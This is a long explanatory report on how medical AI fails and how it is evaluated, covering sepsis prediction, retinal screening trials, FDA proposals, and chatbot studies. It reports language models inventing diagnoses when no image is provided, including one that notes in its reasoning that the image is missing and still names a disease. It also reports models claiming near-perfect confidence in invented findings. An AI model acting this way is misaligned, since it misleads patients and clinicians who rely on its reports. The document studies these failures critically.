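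A subgroup audit measures a model's performance separately in different groups of patients. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways of choosing the groups. Experts can list the groups in advance but may leave out an important one. A radiologist can look for a pattern in the model's mistakes, which is how the drains were found, but may miss a rare group. Software can also sort the cases into clusters, and people can then inspect those with the most errors. This worked well for pneumothorax, where 17% of the patients in the high-error cluster had a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. But for the limb X-rays, the two clusters contained almost the same mix of known groups.

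Missing information still made audits difficult in 2026. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that failures of medical imaging AI often concentrate in technical, anatomical or demographic groups, but that the records available to developers don't always identify the relevant groups. For example, a hospital may record each patient's age and sex but not how a technician adjusted the machine.

*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) adds that subtle changes in how a hospital takes its images can reduce accuracy without triggering automatic detectors of unfamiliar inputs. It also points out that training tends to make a network less sensitive to irrelevant variation between images, so the internal features that researchers use for clustering may contain little trace of the variation they are looking for.

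### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Chance also affects what a model learns. Training usually involves random choices, such as the network's starting values, and a number called the random seed determines them. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found that models that differed only in their seed could do equally well on the test set but behave very differently under new conditions.

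They call the cause underspecification. The equation $x+y=10$ is a simple example: it has many solutions, and nothing in the equation favours one of them. Training a model has a similar problem. It looks for a model $f$ with a low average penalty, or risk:

$$\mathcal{R}_P(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

Here $x$ is an input such as an X-ray, $y$ is the correct label and $\ell$ is the penalty for the model's output. $P$ is the population that supplies both the training and test cases. The process is underspecified if it could return many different models with nearly the lowest possible risk. They all do about equally well on average in $P$, but the formula doesn't constrain what they do in other populations.

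Suppose a shadow on the lung and a marker in the corner of the image identify a disease equally well in the training data. One training run may produce a model that uses the shadow, and another a model that uses the marker. Both are right 95% of the time on the test set. At a hospital that doesn't use the marker, the first model is still right 95% of the time, but the second model's predictions are no better than chance.

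Underspecification differs from the pneumonia example, where recognising the hospital improved the test score. Training for the highest score there would tend to produce a model that uses the shortcut, so retraining would reproduce the fault. With underspecification, a sound model with the same score exists, but training may or may not produce it. An additional test could identify the sound model without any loss of accuracy on the original population.

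D'Amour and colleagues looked for the problem in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. They retrained models, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed, and compared them on stress tests, which each probe a particular aspect of a model's behaviour. In every field, models with equivalent scores on ordinary tests gave different results on the stress tests.

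Some of these tests compare groups of patients, as a subgroup audit does. Others change the test population, for example by using images from a different instrument. A third kind changes one feature of a single case and checks whether the output changes when it shouldn't. Swapping the left-right markers on the COVID-19 images was one such test. DeGrave's team also allowed for chance in training by creating and auditing hundreds of models, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays*.

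A maker can use the same method to estimate how much chance matters. If, hypothetically, 20 retrained versions had sensitivities between 70% and 90% on images from a new scanner, the ordinary test would not have shown how well the product will perform there. But this works only for conditions the maker thinks to test. Underspecification also complicates updates, because a new version with the same test score as the old one may fail for different patients.

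Models have become much larger since the experiments in 2020, but size alone doesn't remove the problem. D'Amour and colleagues note that underspecification can result from having more adjustable values than training cases, and a larger model adapted to the same hospital's data has even more of these values. Similar experiments on current foundation models could test whether learning from a vast general dataset first makes the results more consistent.

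### New scanners, populations and mixes of disease

Distribution shift is a difference between the patients or data a model was built on and those it is used on. It can cause errors even if the model has learned only genuine signs of disease, because a new scanner or a patient's other illnesses may make those signs look different.

A well-known clinical example is the Epic Sepsis Model. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill. Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model calculates a risk score every 15 minutes, and staff decide how to respond to its alerts, but an autonomous system could go wrong for the same reasons.

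Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested a sepsis prediction model on the records of 27,697 patients over 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. The model had an AUC of 0.63. It issued alerts in 18% of the stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis, or 67%. Only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

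Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. Part of the gap came from how the two analyses measured sepsis rather than from differences between Michigan's patients and those in Epic's data. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and had dated its onset from the moment a clinician intervened. The Michigan researchers used a different definition and left out scores produced after a clinician had acted. One of them, Karandeep Singh, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition of sepsis wasn't the clinically meaningful one.

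The model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Such an order resembles the chest drain because it is a sign that a doctor already suspects an infection. It therefore improves the score only for patients someone has already noticed. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model identified only 183 who had not received antibiotics in time.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs in outside evaluations of the model's first version ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

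Epic released a second version in 2022. It allows each hospital to adjust the model using its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it over 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, all of which had made this adjustment. It did better than the first version at every site, but the sites still differed a good deal:

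| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off score that catches 60% of sepsis | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients without sepsis whom the model flags | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Flagged patients who have sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's cut-off of 37 instead of using 14, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis patients.

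The AUCs may even be slightly too high, because the study counted patients as having sepsis partly based on orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures, and an alert may prompt a doctor to place those orders. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, although sepsis rates stayed consistent with earlier rates after the new version was introduced.

Some of the variation was foreseeable. Earlier research had suggested that sepsis is harder to predict when it begins in hospital than when patients arrive with it, and the model was weaker at the two sites that consisted only of a specialist referral hospital. But this indicates only the direction of the effect, so a hospital needs data from its own patients to measure the effect's size and set the cut-off.

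The study also audited the model's performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Performance varied with each group's sepsis rate, and the researchers found no other major differences. A hospital that relied on this kind of audit alone could have concluded that the model worked much the same for everyone, even though its performance depended heavily on which hospital a patient was in.

### How far the remedies go

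Training on data from more hospitals may reduce these errors, but it can also introduce a shortcut. In the pneumonia study, the network trained at two hospitals had the highest AUC in Indiana, though with so few cases the difference may be due to chance. In the experiment with artificial prevalences, networks trained on hospitals with very different disease rates did worse in Indiana than networks trained on hospitals with equal rates. Developers therefore need to consider how common the disease is at each hospital as well as how many hospitals they include.

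Developers can also train a model to ignore a known shortcut. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) trained a model to ignore the direction in which the X-ray beam passes through the chest, and the model did better on data from outside hospitals. Someone must identify the shortcut before this method can be used. The method also fails for data like the early COVID-19 collections, because if every positive image comes from one source and every negative image from another, a model that can't distinguish the sources can't distinguish the diagnoses.

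Explanation maps exposed the markers on the COVID-19 images, but the maps require interpretation. A highlighted lung is reassuring only if the model is responding to disease there and not to the sharpness of the image. DeGrave and colleagues also tested their suspicions by altering images.

Most of these checks could take place before a product reaches patients. Labelling chest drains in a test set or moving a marker from one image to another requires no new patients. The checks on the first Epic model came late, and hundreds of hospitals were already using it when the Michigan results appeared in 2021. Even a thorough check covers only the groups and changes that somebody has thought of or that a clustering program happens to separate.

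### Why these errors repeat

Errors from shortcuts and hidden subgroups aren't independent, because a system that misses one patient is more likely to miss similar patients. For example, software that misses a collapsed lung because the patient has no chest drain will tend to miss it in the next patient without a drain. Sending the image to a second hospital that runs the same version would add little protection, because the software there would probably repeat the mistake.

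Brady, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, repeat a warning that widespread use of autonomous systems can raise the risk of systemic errors with serious consequences. A standard formula from statistics shows why. Suppose that $n$ hospitals of equal size use a system, and that the miss rate at each typically differs from the forecast by $\sigma$. The variance of the average miss rate across all of them is:

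$$\text{variance}=\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

The correlation $\rho$ is 0 if the hospitals' deviations are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall together. Suppose there are 100 hospitals, each with a typical deviation of 4 percentage points. If the deviations are unrelated, they mostly cancel out, and the average across hospitals typically differs from the forecast by only 0.4 points. If the correlation is 0.5, the average typically differs by about 2.8 points, and adding more hospitals barely reduces this. An insurer or regulator who assumed the deviations were unrelated would then greatly underestimate the chance of a very bad year.

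Errors that repeat are easier to correct than random errors, which have no pattern to find. Once someone finds the pattern, the maker can exclude the affected patients or release one correction for every site to install.

Fitting a model to each hospital's data makes hospitals less likely to share identical faults, but it also makes a good result at one hospital weaker evidence about the next. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the first Epic model as having fixed coefficients, so an error in one of them would have affected every hospital that used it. The second version learns from each hospital's own data, so hospitals are no longer running quite the same model.

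Some faults still occur at every site. The second version of Epic's sepsis model is unreliable in the first hour after a patient arrives unless a blood count is available, and Epic recommends discarding those early scores. At Michigan, 30% of the patients with sepsis met the criteria for it within that hour and without a blood count, so they had no reliable score before the sepsis began. At Emory, about 10% did. The shares differ because the limitation affects more patients where blood results take longer or sepsis starts sooner.

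## Why systems built on language models are harder to predict

Epic's sepsis model takes a fixed set of items from a patient's record and returns a score. A system built on a language model takes free text and returns free text, so its maker can't list in advance what patients will type or what the system will answer. In a paper for its advisory committee, the FDA noted that such products can also give different outputs for the same input and often rely on models that change rapidly.

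The maker of a clinical system often uses another company's language model. If the supplier replaces that model, patients no longer use the system that the maker tested. The new model could behave differently even if its test score is similar, as D'Amour's retrained networks did.

### Questions nobody can list in advance

A forecast based on a retinal trial depends on future eyes and photographs resembling the tested ones. A forecast for a chatbot also depends on people asking questions similar to the tested ones and wording them in similar ways.

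The error rate can depend heavily on what people ask. General chatbots answered everyday health questions with nearly 76% accuracy, according to Penn State's *Calling Doctor GPT*. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* describes a study in which five general chatbots did much worse, but the researchers had chosen subjects that attract misinformation and used adversarial questions. They acknowledge that this may have overstated the problem. A clinic could not use either figure to predict how often a chatbot will mislead the clinic's patients.

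A user's wording can also change the advice a system gives. OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) describes two people with similar symptoms of a life-threatening condition who got opposite advice from a chatbot. It advised the person with the less explicit description to take aspirin and stay home.

Andrew Bean led a randomised study of general chatbots with 1,298 people in the UK. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) concluded that people trying to diagnose themselves were better off with online searches or their own judgment than with a chatbot. Yet when the researchers gave the same scenarios directly to the chatbots, the chatbots identified relevant conditions in the vast majority of cases, according to Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*. Some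 users left out important details, and the chatbots misinterpreted other details. Sometimes a chatbot named the right condition and the user didn't notice.

A chatbot can do much worse with the public than it does on a test with complete, well-written cases. LumineticsCore rejects blurred photographs, but no check that simple can screen out vague descriptions, so the chatbot has to work out what is missing and ask for it.

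People may also type false information. In a 2025 experiment, researchers wrote 300 medical queries that each contained one invented detail, such as a laboratory test called "serum neurostatin". Six chatbots accepted and elaborated on the invented details in 50% to 82% of cases, according to *AI Chatbots Easily Misled By Fake Medical Info*. Adding a one-line warning to the prompt sharply reduced these errors. The safety of a model can therefore depend heavily on the instructions a company gives it.

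### The same question, different answers

A language model writes its reply one word, or part of a word, at a time. At each step it calculates a score $z_i$ for every possible next word, and the software usually picks one at random, with probability:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is a setting called the temperature. Suppose the only possible next words are "urgent" and "routine", and "urgent" scores one point higher. The software picks "urgent" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% of the time at 0.5, and almost always as the temperature approaches zero. It then adds the word it picked to the input for the next step, so one random choice can change the rest of the reply.

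A temperature near zero makes the answers more consistent but no more accurate. If "routine" has the higher score for a patient who needs urgent care, that patient will get the wrong answer nearly every time. The scores may also change if the patient words the question differently.

In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) asked three general models the same questions 100 times each, at a temperature of 1. When the question came from a 32-year-old Black man asking about his chest X-ray, GPT-5.4 diagnosed sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, 77 times and gave no diagnosis the other 23 times. Claude Opus 4.7 diagnosed sarcoidosis 43 times.

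Testers who run each case only once can't tell whether a system errs at random or always gets the same cases wrong. A system with a 10% chance of error on every yes-or-no question has the same error rate as one that is always wrong about the same 10% of questions. If the maker runs each question three times and takes the majority answer, the first system's error rate falls to 2.8%, but the second's stays at 10%. For a question like the one about sarcoidosis, a majority vote would make matters worse by raising the chance of that diagnosis from 77% to about 87%.

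### Diagnoses without an image

No model should have answered sarcoidosis, because there was no X-ray. Vohra, a master's student at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted to know what models do when a medical image is missing. This could happen in a hospital if software fails to retrieve a scan or passes on only the description of the patient.

Each prompt stated that it came with one image, supposedly a chest X-ray, a brain MRI or a photograph of a mole. It asked for a description of the image and a final diagnosis, and required the model to fill in a form whose diagnosis field it could leave empty. Some prompts did not describe the patient, and the others gave one of 12 combinations of age, sex and race. Three models each answered the 39 resulting prompts 100 times, producing 11,700 responses.

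Three language models invented a diagnosis in 18% of their responses on average, according to Sapio (2026), in *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data*. But the rates in Vohra's paper imply that GPT-5.4 invented a diagnosis in nearly half of its responses, Claude in about 4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in fewer than 1%.

Claude's errors were rare but very concentrated. When a 65-year-old white man asked about a "skin mole", Claude diagnosed melanoma in 94 of 100 responses. When Vohra changed "mole" to "lesion", it gave no diagnosis in any of 100 responses. The same change had little effect on GPT-5.4. For one group of patients, its rate of diagnosing seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth, rose from 62% to 65%. A tester who had used only the word "lesion" would have found no fault in Claude's answers for this patient.

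Melanoma really is more common among older white men, and sarcoidosis among Black Americans. Vohra notes that the experiment can't show whether the models had learned accurate prevalences or a bias. Either way, higher prevalence in a group doesn't justify diagnosing a disease from a nonexistent picture.

In 62 of its 94 melanoma responses, Claude wrote in its reasoning that the image was missing but still named a disease in the diagnosis field. A doctor who read the whole response might notice this, but an autonomous system that copied only the diagnosis field would put the disease in the patient's record without noting that the image was missing.

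The form also had a field for the model to report whether an image was present. None of the 11,700 responses had both a "no" in that field and a diagnosis, so a safeguard that relied on the field would have caught none of the invented diagnoses. A better safeguard is ordinary code that checks for an image file before the model runs. The prompt's false claim about an attachment may also have raised the rates, so they don't predict the rates in other set-ups.

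Models also invent findings when they do have an image. *HalluCXR* (2026) analysed 15,408 outputs from six models that accept both images and text, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. Given a normal chest X-ray, five of the six invented signs of disease and reported near-perfect confidence. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) suggests this may happen because the language part of such a model produces a plausible diagnosis without making enough use of the image. In one of its tests on skin images, a model that should have declined to answer diagnosed basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, in 88% of cases.

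### When information becomes an instruction

A conversation can take a system outside its intended use without any single reply looking like a departure. Suppose a woman with diabetes asks how long-acting insulin works, then what a normal morning blood sugar is, and then mentions her own reading and dose. If the system replies that people with her reading usually take four more units, it has in effect changed her prescription. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA recognises in its August 2026 discussion paper that information and instruction may lie on a continuum.

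Nobody can test every possible conversation. If a patient could say only five things at each of ten turns, there would be about 9.8 million conversations to test. Small risks also add up. If each reply had an independent 1% chance of giving unsafe advice, 26% of conversations with 30 replies would contain some. In practice the replies aren't independent, because the model receives the earlier conversation as part of its input. A mistaken assumption in the third reply can affect all the later ones, which would concentrate the errors in fewer conversations but make those conversations worse.

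Missed emergencies are the most serious failure of this kind. OPB reports a study in which general chatbots treated 52% of emergency cases as less serious than they were. Sometimes the chatbots identified the condition correctly but didn't convey how urgent it was, so a test that graded only the diagnosis would not have caught the error.

The 52% is incomplete without a matching figure for patients who weren't in danger, because a chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would miss no emergencies but would fill emergency departments with people who had colds.

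### Seventy-five errors in ten answers

A treatment plan is harder to grade than a diagnosis because it can be partly right. *Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Almeida, Borges and colleagues, 2026) tested research systems on 72 real cases from a private clinic in Brazil, 18 from each of the four stages of the disease. The systems wrote recommendations from a summary of each case.

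A separate run of Google's gemini-3.5-flash, with access to what the patients' doctors had decided, produced 1,147 marking criteria, each worth between −10 and +10 points. The score for a case was:

$$s=\frac{\sum_j I_j\,p_j}{\sum_j \max(0,p_j)}$$

Here $p_j$ is the number of points for criterion $j$, and $I_j$ is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect answer scores 1. The best system averaged 0.594. It let Claude Opus 4.8 create helper agents and used another agent to check the facts. Averaged over all the systems, scores were highest for stage I cancers (0.545) and lowest for stage III (0.441), where treatment decisions tend to be more complicated.

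A score like this is hard to turn into a forecast of harm. Suppose the desirable parts of an answer are worth 20 points in total and one dangerous mistake subtracts 10. An answer that earns 10 points and makes no mistake scores 0.5, and so does an answer that earns all 20 but makes the dangerous mistake.

To see what the errors were, an oncologist checked every claim in ten answers from one of the highest-scoring systems, which used gemini-3.5-flash. She or he found 75 errors:

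| Error | Number |
|---|---|
| Right recommendation, wrong reason | 17 |
| Wrong or imprecise recommendation | 15 |
| Real source that doesn't support the claim | 12 |
| Missing recommendation | 12 |
| Overconfident statement | 8 |
| Incomplete reason | 5 |
| Outdated claim | 4 |
| Invented source | 2 |

The wrong and missing recommendations matter most if nobody reviews the plan. The ten answers had 27 such errors in total after going through the fact-checking agent.

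Ten answers and one reviewer are too few for a reliable error rate, and the review didn't measure how much harm each error could have done. Almeida and colleagues also point out that the reference decisions may reflect local practice. The oncologist spent 15 hours and 45 minutes on the ten answers, so reviewing 1,000 at that rate would take about 1,575 hours, or most of a working year. Somebody would also have to mark new answers after each update to a treatment adviser, whereas evaluators can retest an updated retinal device on the same labelled photographs.

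### Better results, and narrower products

OPB notes that language models have sometimes matched or beaten physicians on diagnostic reasoning tasks. Almeida and colleagues describe EvoMDT, a system that used five agents to plan treatment for 405 real cancer patients. Its answers were comparable in quality to those of physicians and quicker to produce. The patients' data were retrospective, so nobody was treated based on the system's recommendations.

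None of the experiments above tested a medical product with FDA authorisation. A company can restrict a product far more tightly than a general chatbot. One example is UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025 for use under a clinician's supervision. According to the consultancy Innolitics, UpDoc's language model talks to the patient, but fixed rules determine the medical decision. MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. This seems to conflict with Innolitics's account, but the two may differ on whether a product like UpDoc counts.

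This design makes errors more predictable. The maker can test the rules on every combination of readings they accept, as it could for an insulin pump. The model can still misinterpret what a patient says and pass the wrong reading to the rules, but it can't produce a treatment that isn't in the rules.

### The FDA's proposed tests

The FDA's discussion paper considers how to evaluate such products before release. It is not guidance, and the FDA states that it doesn't communicate what evidence the agency will expect from companies. Innolitics reports several examples of where functions would fall on the paper's two axes, autonomy and the harm that a wrong output could do:

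| | Lower consequences | Higher consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Gives information or advice | Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Advising whether to go to hospital with chest pain |
| Acts by itself | Prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection | Starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

Advice can be high-risk even if the software never takes an action. The risk also depends on who receives the advice, because a specialist may be able to check an output that a patient or a generalist can't. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that even a simple measurement may carry significant risk if its users can't tell whether it is correct.

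The FDA is considering a two-stage approach to testing, which it calls competency-based. The first stage is benchmarking, which means running the product through many test cases away from patients. The FDA wants companies to test the final product as they will deploy it, not the foundation model alone, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. This makes sense given how much a one-line warning or a change of noun can alter a model's answers.

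Innolitics lists ten elements that benchmarking could cover. Three concern safety: recognising emergencies, staying within the intended use, and expressing uncertainty. Four concern clinical skill, including calculations and the ability to ask the right follow-up questions. Two concern whether performance holds up, one across patient groups and the other across repeated runs, rewordings and long conversations. The last applies to systems that carry out several steps or use other software. Too much caution also counts as a failure, whether the system sends healthy people to hospital or refuses questions it should answer.

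The second stage, clinical confirmation, offers five approaches in order of increasing rigour:

1. The company runs the product on stored data from real patients.
2. The product runs during real care, but clinicians don't see its output.
3. Trained actors play patients.
4. Clinicians judge the product's output on real cases.
5. A prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial, follows patients whose care involves the product.

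Stored records can't show what happens when a patient forgets to mention a symptom. Trained actors can show some of this, but they follow a script, and Bean's study suggests that much of the trouble comes from the untidy behaviour of real users. Running the product silently works for software that reads records but is harder for a chatbot, because a patient has to talk to it before it produces any output to judge.

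The FDA says that some devices might not need a prospective study. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's discussion paper doesn't specify how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the three existing risk classes for medical devices.

### Does passing an examination predict what a model will do?

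The competency approach is modelled on how physicians qualify. They pass examinations and practise under supervision, but they are not tested on every case they might later treat. Innolitics reports that the FDA makes the same argument for software with open-ended inputs. According to RAPS, two of the studies that the FDA cites go further, calling generative AI "too broad, adaptive, and opaque" for the current device framework. They propose licensing examinations, supervised practice and periodic re-evaluation.

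The analogy is weakest at the examination. A medical board can learn something about a doctor from a few hundred questions partly because it doesn't have to test abilities that everyone who has been through medical school has. Any candidate who can describe melanoma will notice when there is no photograph in front of her, and won't change her diagnosis because someone says "lesion" instead of "mole". GPT-5.4 and Claude both diagnosed diseases without an image, and Claude's diagnosis also changed depending on which of the two words was used. A benchmark for software therefore has to test abilities that an examination for doctors can leave out, but it is hard to know which ones.

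A model may also have seen the test questions during training. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models on 2,756 cases from online medical communities, where verified physicians had answered them. It compared each model's results on cases from before and after its training data ended, and 84% of the models did worse on the later cases. Some models may have memorised older cases, and medical knowledge may also have changed since their training. Either way, scores on the older cases overstated how well these models did on newer ones.

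The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 39.2% under a points system like the one in the breast cancer study, so this doesn't mean 61% of its answers were wrong. Between 35% and 48% of the failures came from not adapting medical knowledge to the particular patient, which a test of medical facts could easily miss. Newer models may do better, since performance in the breast cancer study seemed to rise with newer releases.

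A company can test software far more extensively than an examiner can test a doctor. It can run the product on thousands of cases and repeat and reword each one, and the results apply to every clinic that uses the same version. If a product makes no dangerous errors in $n$ independent cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its error rate is about $3/n$, or 0.1% for 3,000 cases. An error rate at that limit would still mean 1,000 dangerous errors in a million conversations, and the calculation holds only if the test cases are a fair sample of what patients will say. Nobody has such a sample yet for a new product with free-text input.

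A high benchmark score is therefore much better evidence that a product lacks known faults than of how it will behave with the public. This is a reason to keep the clinical stage for any product high on the FDA's grid. The proposal doesn't treat passing an examination as sufficient, and the FDA describes the physician model as an inspiration only "at a high level".

The FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper, with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *Stakeholders offer competing views on FDA's regulatory approach*. Patients, healthcare providers and companies all commented, according to Reuter (2026) in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce calls the two axes "a meaningful conceptual advance" but asks the FDA to refine them. The Chamber, whose members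 include device makers and suppliers of foundation models, warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. It also wants the framework to reflect healthcare providers' experience, with clinician oversight central to the design.

Formal rules may take a long time. Covington notes that the FDA issued a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that the main guidance came years later. In early November 2026, ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* described the FDA as still developing its approach. Congress may act in the meantime. Senator Bill Cassidy, a physician who chairs the Senate health committee, has released a draft bill that would define which AI health products fall under the FDA and let the agency evaluate software changes on a rolling basis. The committee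 is accepting comments until 1 December.

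## Testing before release, and how the results held up in use

A retinal device is easier to test than a chatbot, because its maker can run it on ordinary patients and count the errors. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports such a test of LumineticsCore, then called IDx-DR, at ten American primary-care practices in 2017. The FDA authorised the device partly because of the results. Researchers in Germany and Poland have since published results from their own clinics, which can be compared with the trial's forecast.

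### What a trial estimates, and for whom

The trial enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy. Practice staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. Professional photographers then took wider, stereoscopic photographs of the same eyes, along with scans of retinal thickness. Three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs, and their majority verdict was the reference standard. IDx, which makes the software, paid for the study, but an outside company locked the software beforehand and kept the results from IDx until the end.

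The analysis covered the 819 participants who had both a result from the software and a complete expert grading. The software flagged 173 of the 198 who had more than mild retinopathy and missed 25. Abràmoff and colleagues estimated the sensitivity at 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and the specificity at 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%). Based on the interval for sensitivity, the software might miss 88 to 182 of every 1,000 future patients with the disease. The estimate exceeded the 85% target for sensitivity, but the interval extends below that target, and the formal test only had to rule out a sensitivity under 75%.

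That interval accounts only for chance, and later patients may differ from the participants. The trial excluded people with persistent blurred vision or previous retinal surgery and used only one camera model. Staff could widen a patient's pupils with eye drops if three attempts at a good photograph failed.

Partway through the study, the researchers began recruiting people with poorly controlled blood sugar to ensure that enough participants had the disease. These recruits made up 101 of the 198 participants with the disease. The analysis corrected the specificity for this change but not the sensitivity. If the extra recruits had more advanced disease, which is easier to see, the software would find a smaller share of cases in an ordinary practice than it did in the study. The extra recruits also raised the prevalence, which was 24% among everyone analysed but 19% among the 500 people recruited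 in the usual way.

Earlier laboratory testing had overestimated how well the software would perform in the trial. An almost identical version had a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory collection of images, which is a miss rate of 3%. The miss rate in the trial was about four times as high. Abràmoff and colleagues attributed this partly to the reference standard. The laboratory readers had judged the same photographs as the software, whereas the Wisconsin readers could see more than twice as much of the retina. The photographs taken by newly trained staff were also of lower quality than those taken by professionals.

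### The rule of three

The software flagged all 16 participants with proliferative retinopathy, an advanced stage in which abnormal new blood vessels grow and can bleed. To see how much a perfect score on 16 patients proves, suppose the true miss rate is $p$. The chance of no misses among $n$ patients is then $(1-p)^n$, and the 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

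$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

This limit, usually called the rule of three, also applied to error-free benchmark tests of chatbots. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and it is accurate once $n$ reaches a few dozen. For 16 patients the exact formula gives a limit of 17%, so software that missed one in six patients with proliferative retinopathy would still have had about a 5% chance of a perfect score.

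To support a claim that the miss rate is below 1 in 1,000, the 3,000 error-free cases must all be patients with the disease. If 1% of the people screened have it, the trial must screen about 300,000 people. One miss raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, so the trial would need 4,700 diseased patients to support the same claim. If proliferative retinopathy occurred at the same rate as among the 819 participants, finding 3,000 cases would require screening about 154,000 people, roughly 170 times the size of the IDx-DR trial.

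A second reason trials miss rare errors is that sensitivity counts every missed patient equally, whether the patient goes blind or has disease that barely qualifies. Suppose a fault makes the software miss 1 in every 1,000 diseased patients, and each patient missed this way goes blind. A trial with 198 diseased patients has only an 18% chance of including one of them. If it does, it records 26 misses instead of 25, and the observed sensitivity falls from 87.4% to 86.9%, a change too small for anyone to notice the fault.

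The rule also assumes that patients are independent, which is false for faults that depend on a clinic's equipment. For these faults, the number of clinics is more informative than the number of patients. If none of ten randomly chosen clinics has a certain fault, up to 26% of all clinics could still have it, however many patients each clinic contributed. The IDx-DR trial had ten clinics, all using the same camera.

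### IDx-DR in Germany and Poland

Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025) tested IDx-DR on 1,716 patients at a specialist diabetes hospital in Karlsburg, north-eastern Germany (*Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*). An ophthalmologist examined every patient within a week, with the patient's pupils dilated. The hospital and a nearby university paid for the study, and the maker of RetCAD, a competing program, analysed the photographs for free.

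Grzybowski, Brona and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software*, compared the same two programs on 758 patients from diabetes clinics in Poznań, Poland. The clinics' screening programme used IDx-DR commercially, and RetCAD was again free of charge.

| | US trial | Karlsburg | Poznań |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a result | 819 | 1,145 | 758 |
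| Reference standard | Experts reading wider photographs | Ophthalmologist examining the eye | Three graders reading the same photographs |
| Sensitivity (95% interval) | 87.2% (81.8–91.2) | 90.2% (85–94) | 99.3% (96.1–99.98) |
| Specificity (95% interval) | 90.7% (88.3–92.7) | 83.0% (80–85) | 69.0% (65.2–72.6) |

(The intervals for Karlsburg follow from the study's counts.)

For patients who received a result, the forecast of sensitivity held up, but specificity was lower than forecast. Among patients without the disease, the software raised false alarms for about 9% in the trial, 17% in Karlsburg and 31% in Poznań. Of the 332 patients it flagged in Poznań, 191 didn't have referable disease.

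Part of the difference comes from how each study decided who was ill. The graders in Poznań saw only the photographs given to the software, so disease outside the frame couldn't count as a miss. They also disagreed with one another a good deal. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.44 among the Polish graders and 0.54 among a second group, in India. A change in the software could also explain some of the difference, but Grzybowski and colleagues give its version number only as "vx.y.z".

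The patients also differed. Those in Karlsburg were aged 6 to 97, whereas the American authorisation begins at 22, and they were in hospital for their diabetes rather than visiting a family doctor. Neither study repeats the trial's conditions, so both are better evidence of what happens when a clinic uses the device for somewhat different patients.

All three studies found the misses because somebody checked the patients whom the software cleared. None of the studies followed the missed patients to see how many lost vision before their next screening, or whether the next photograph revealed the disease.

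### Patients who get no result

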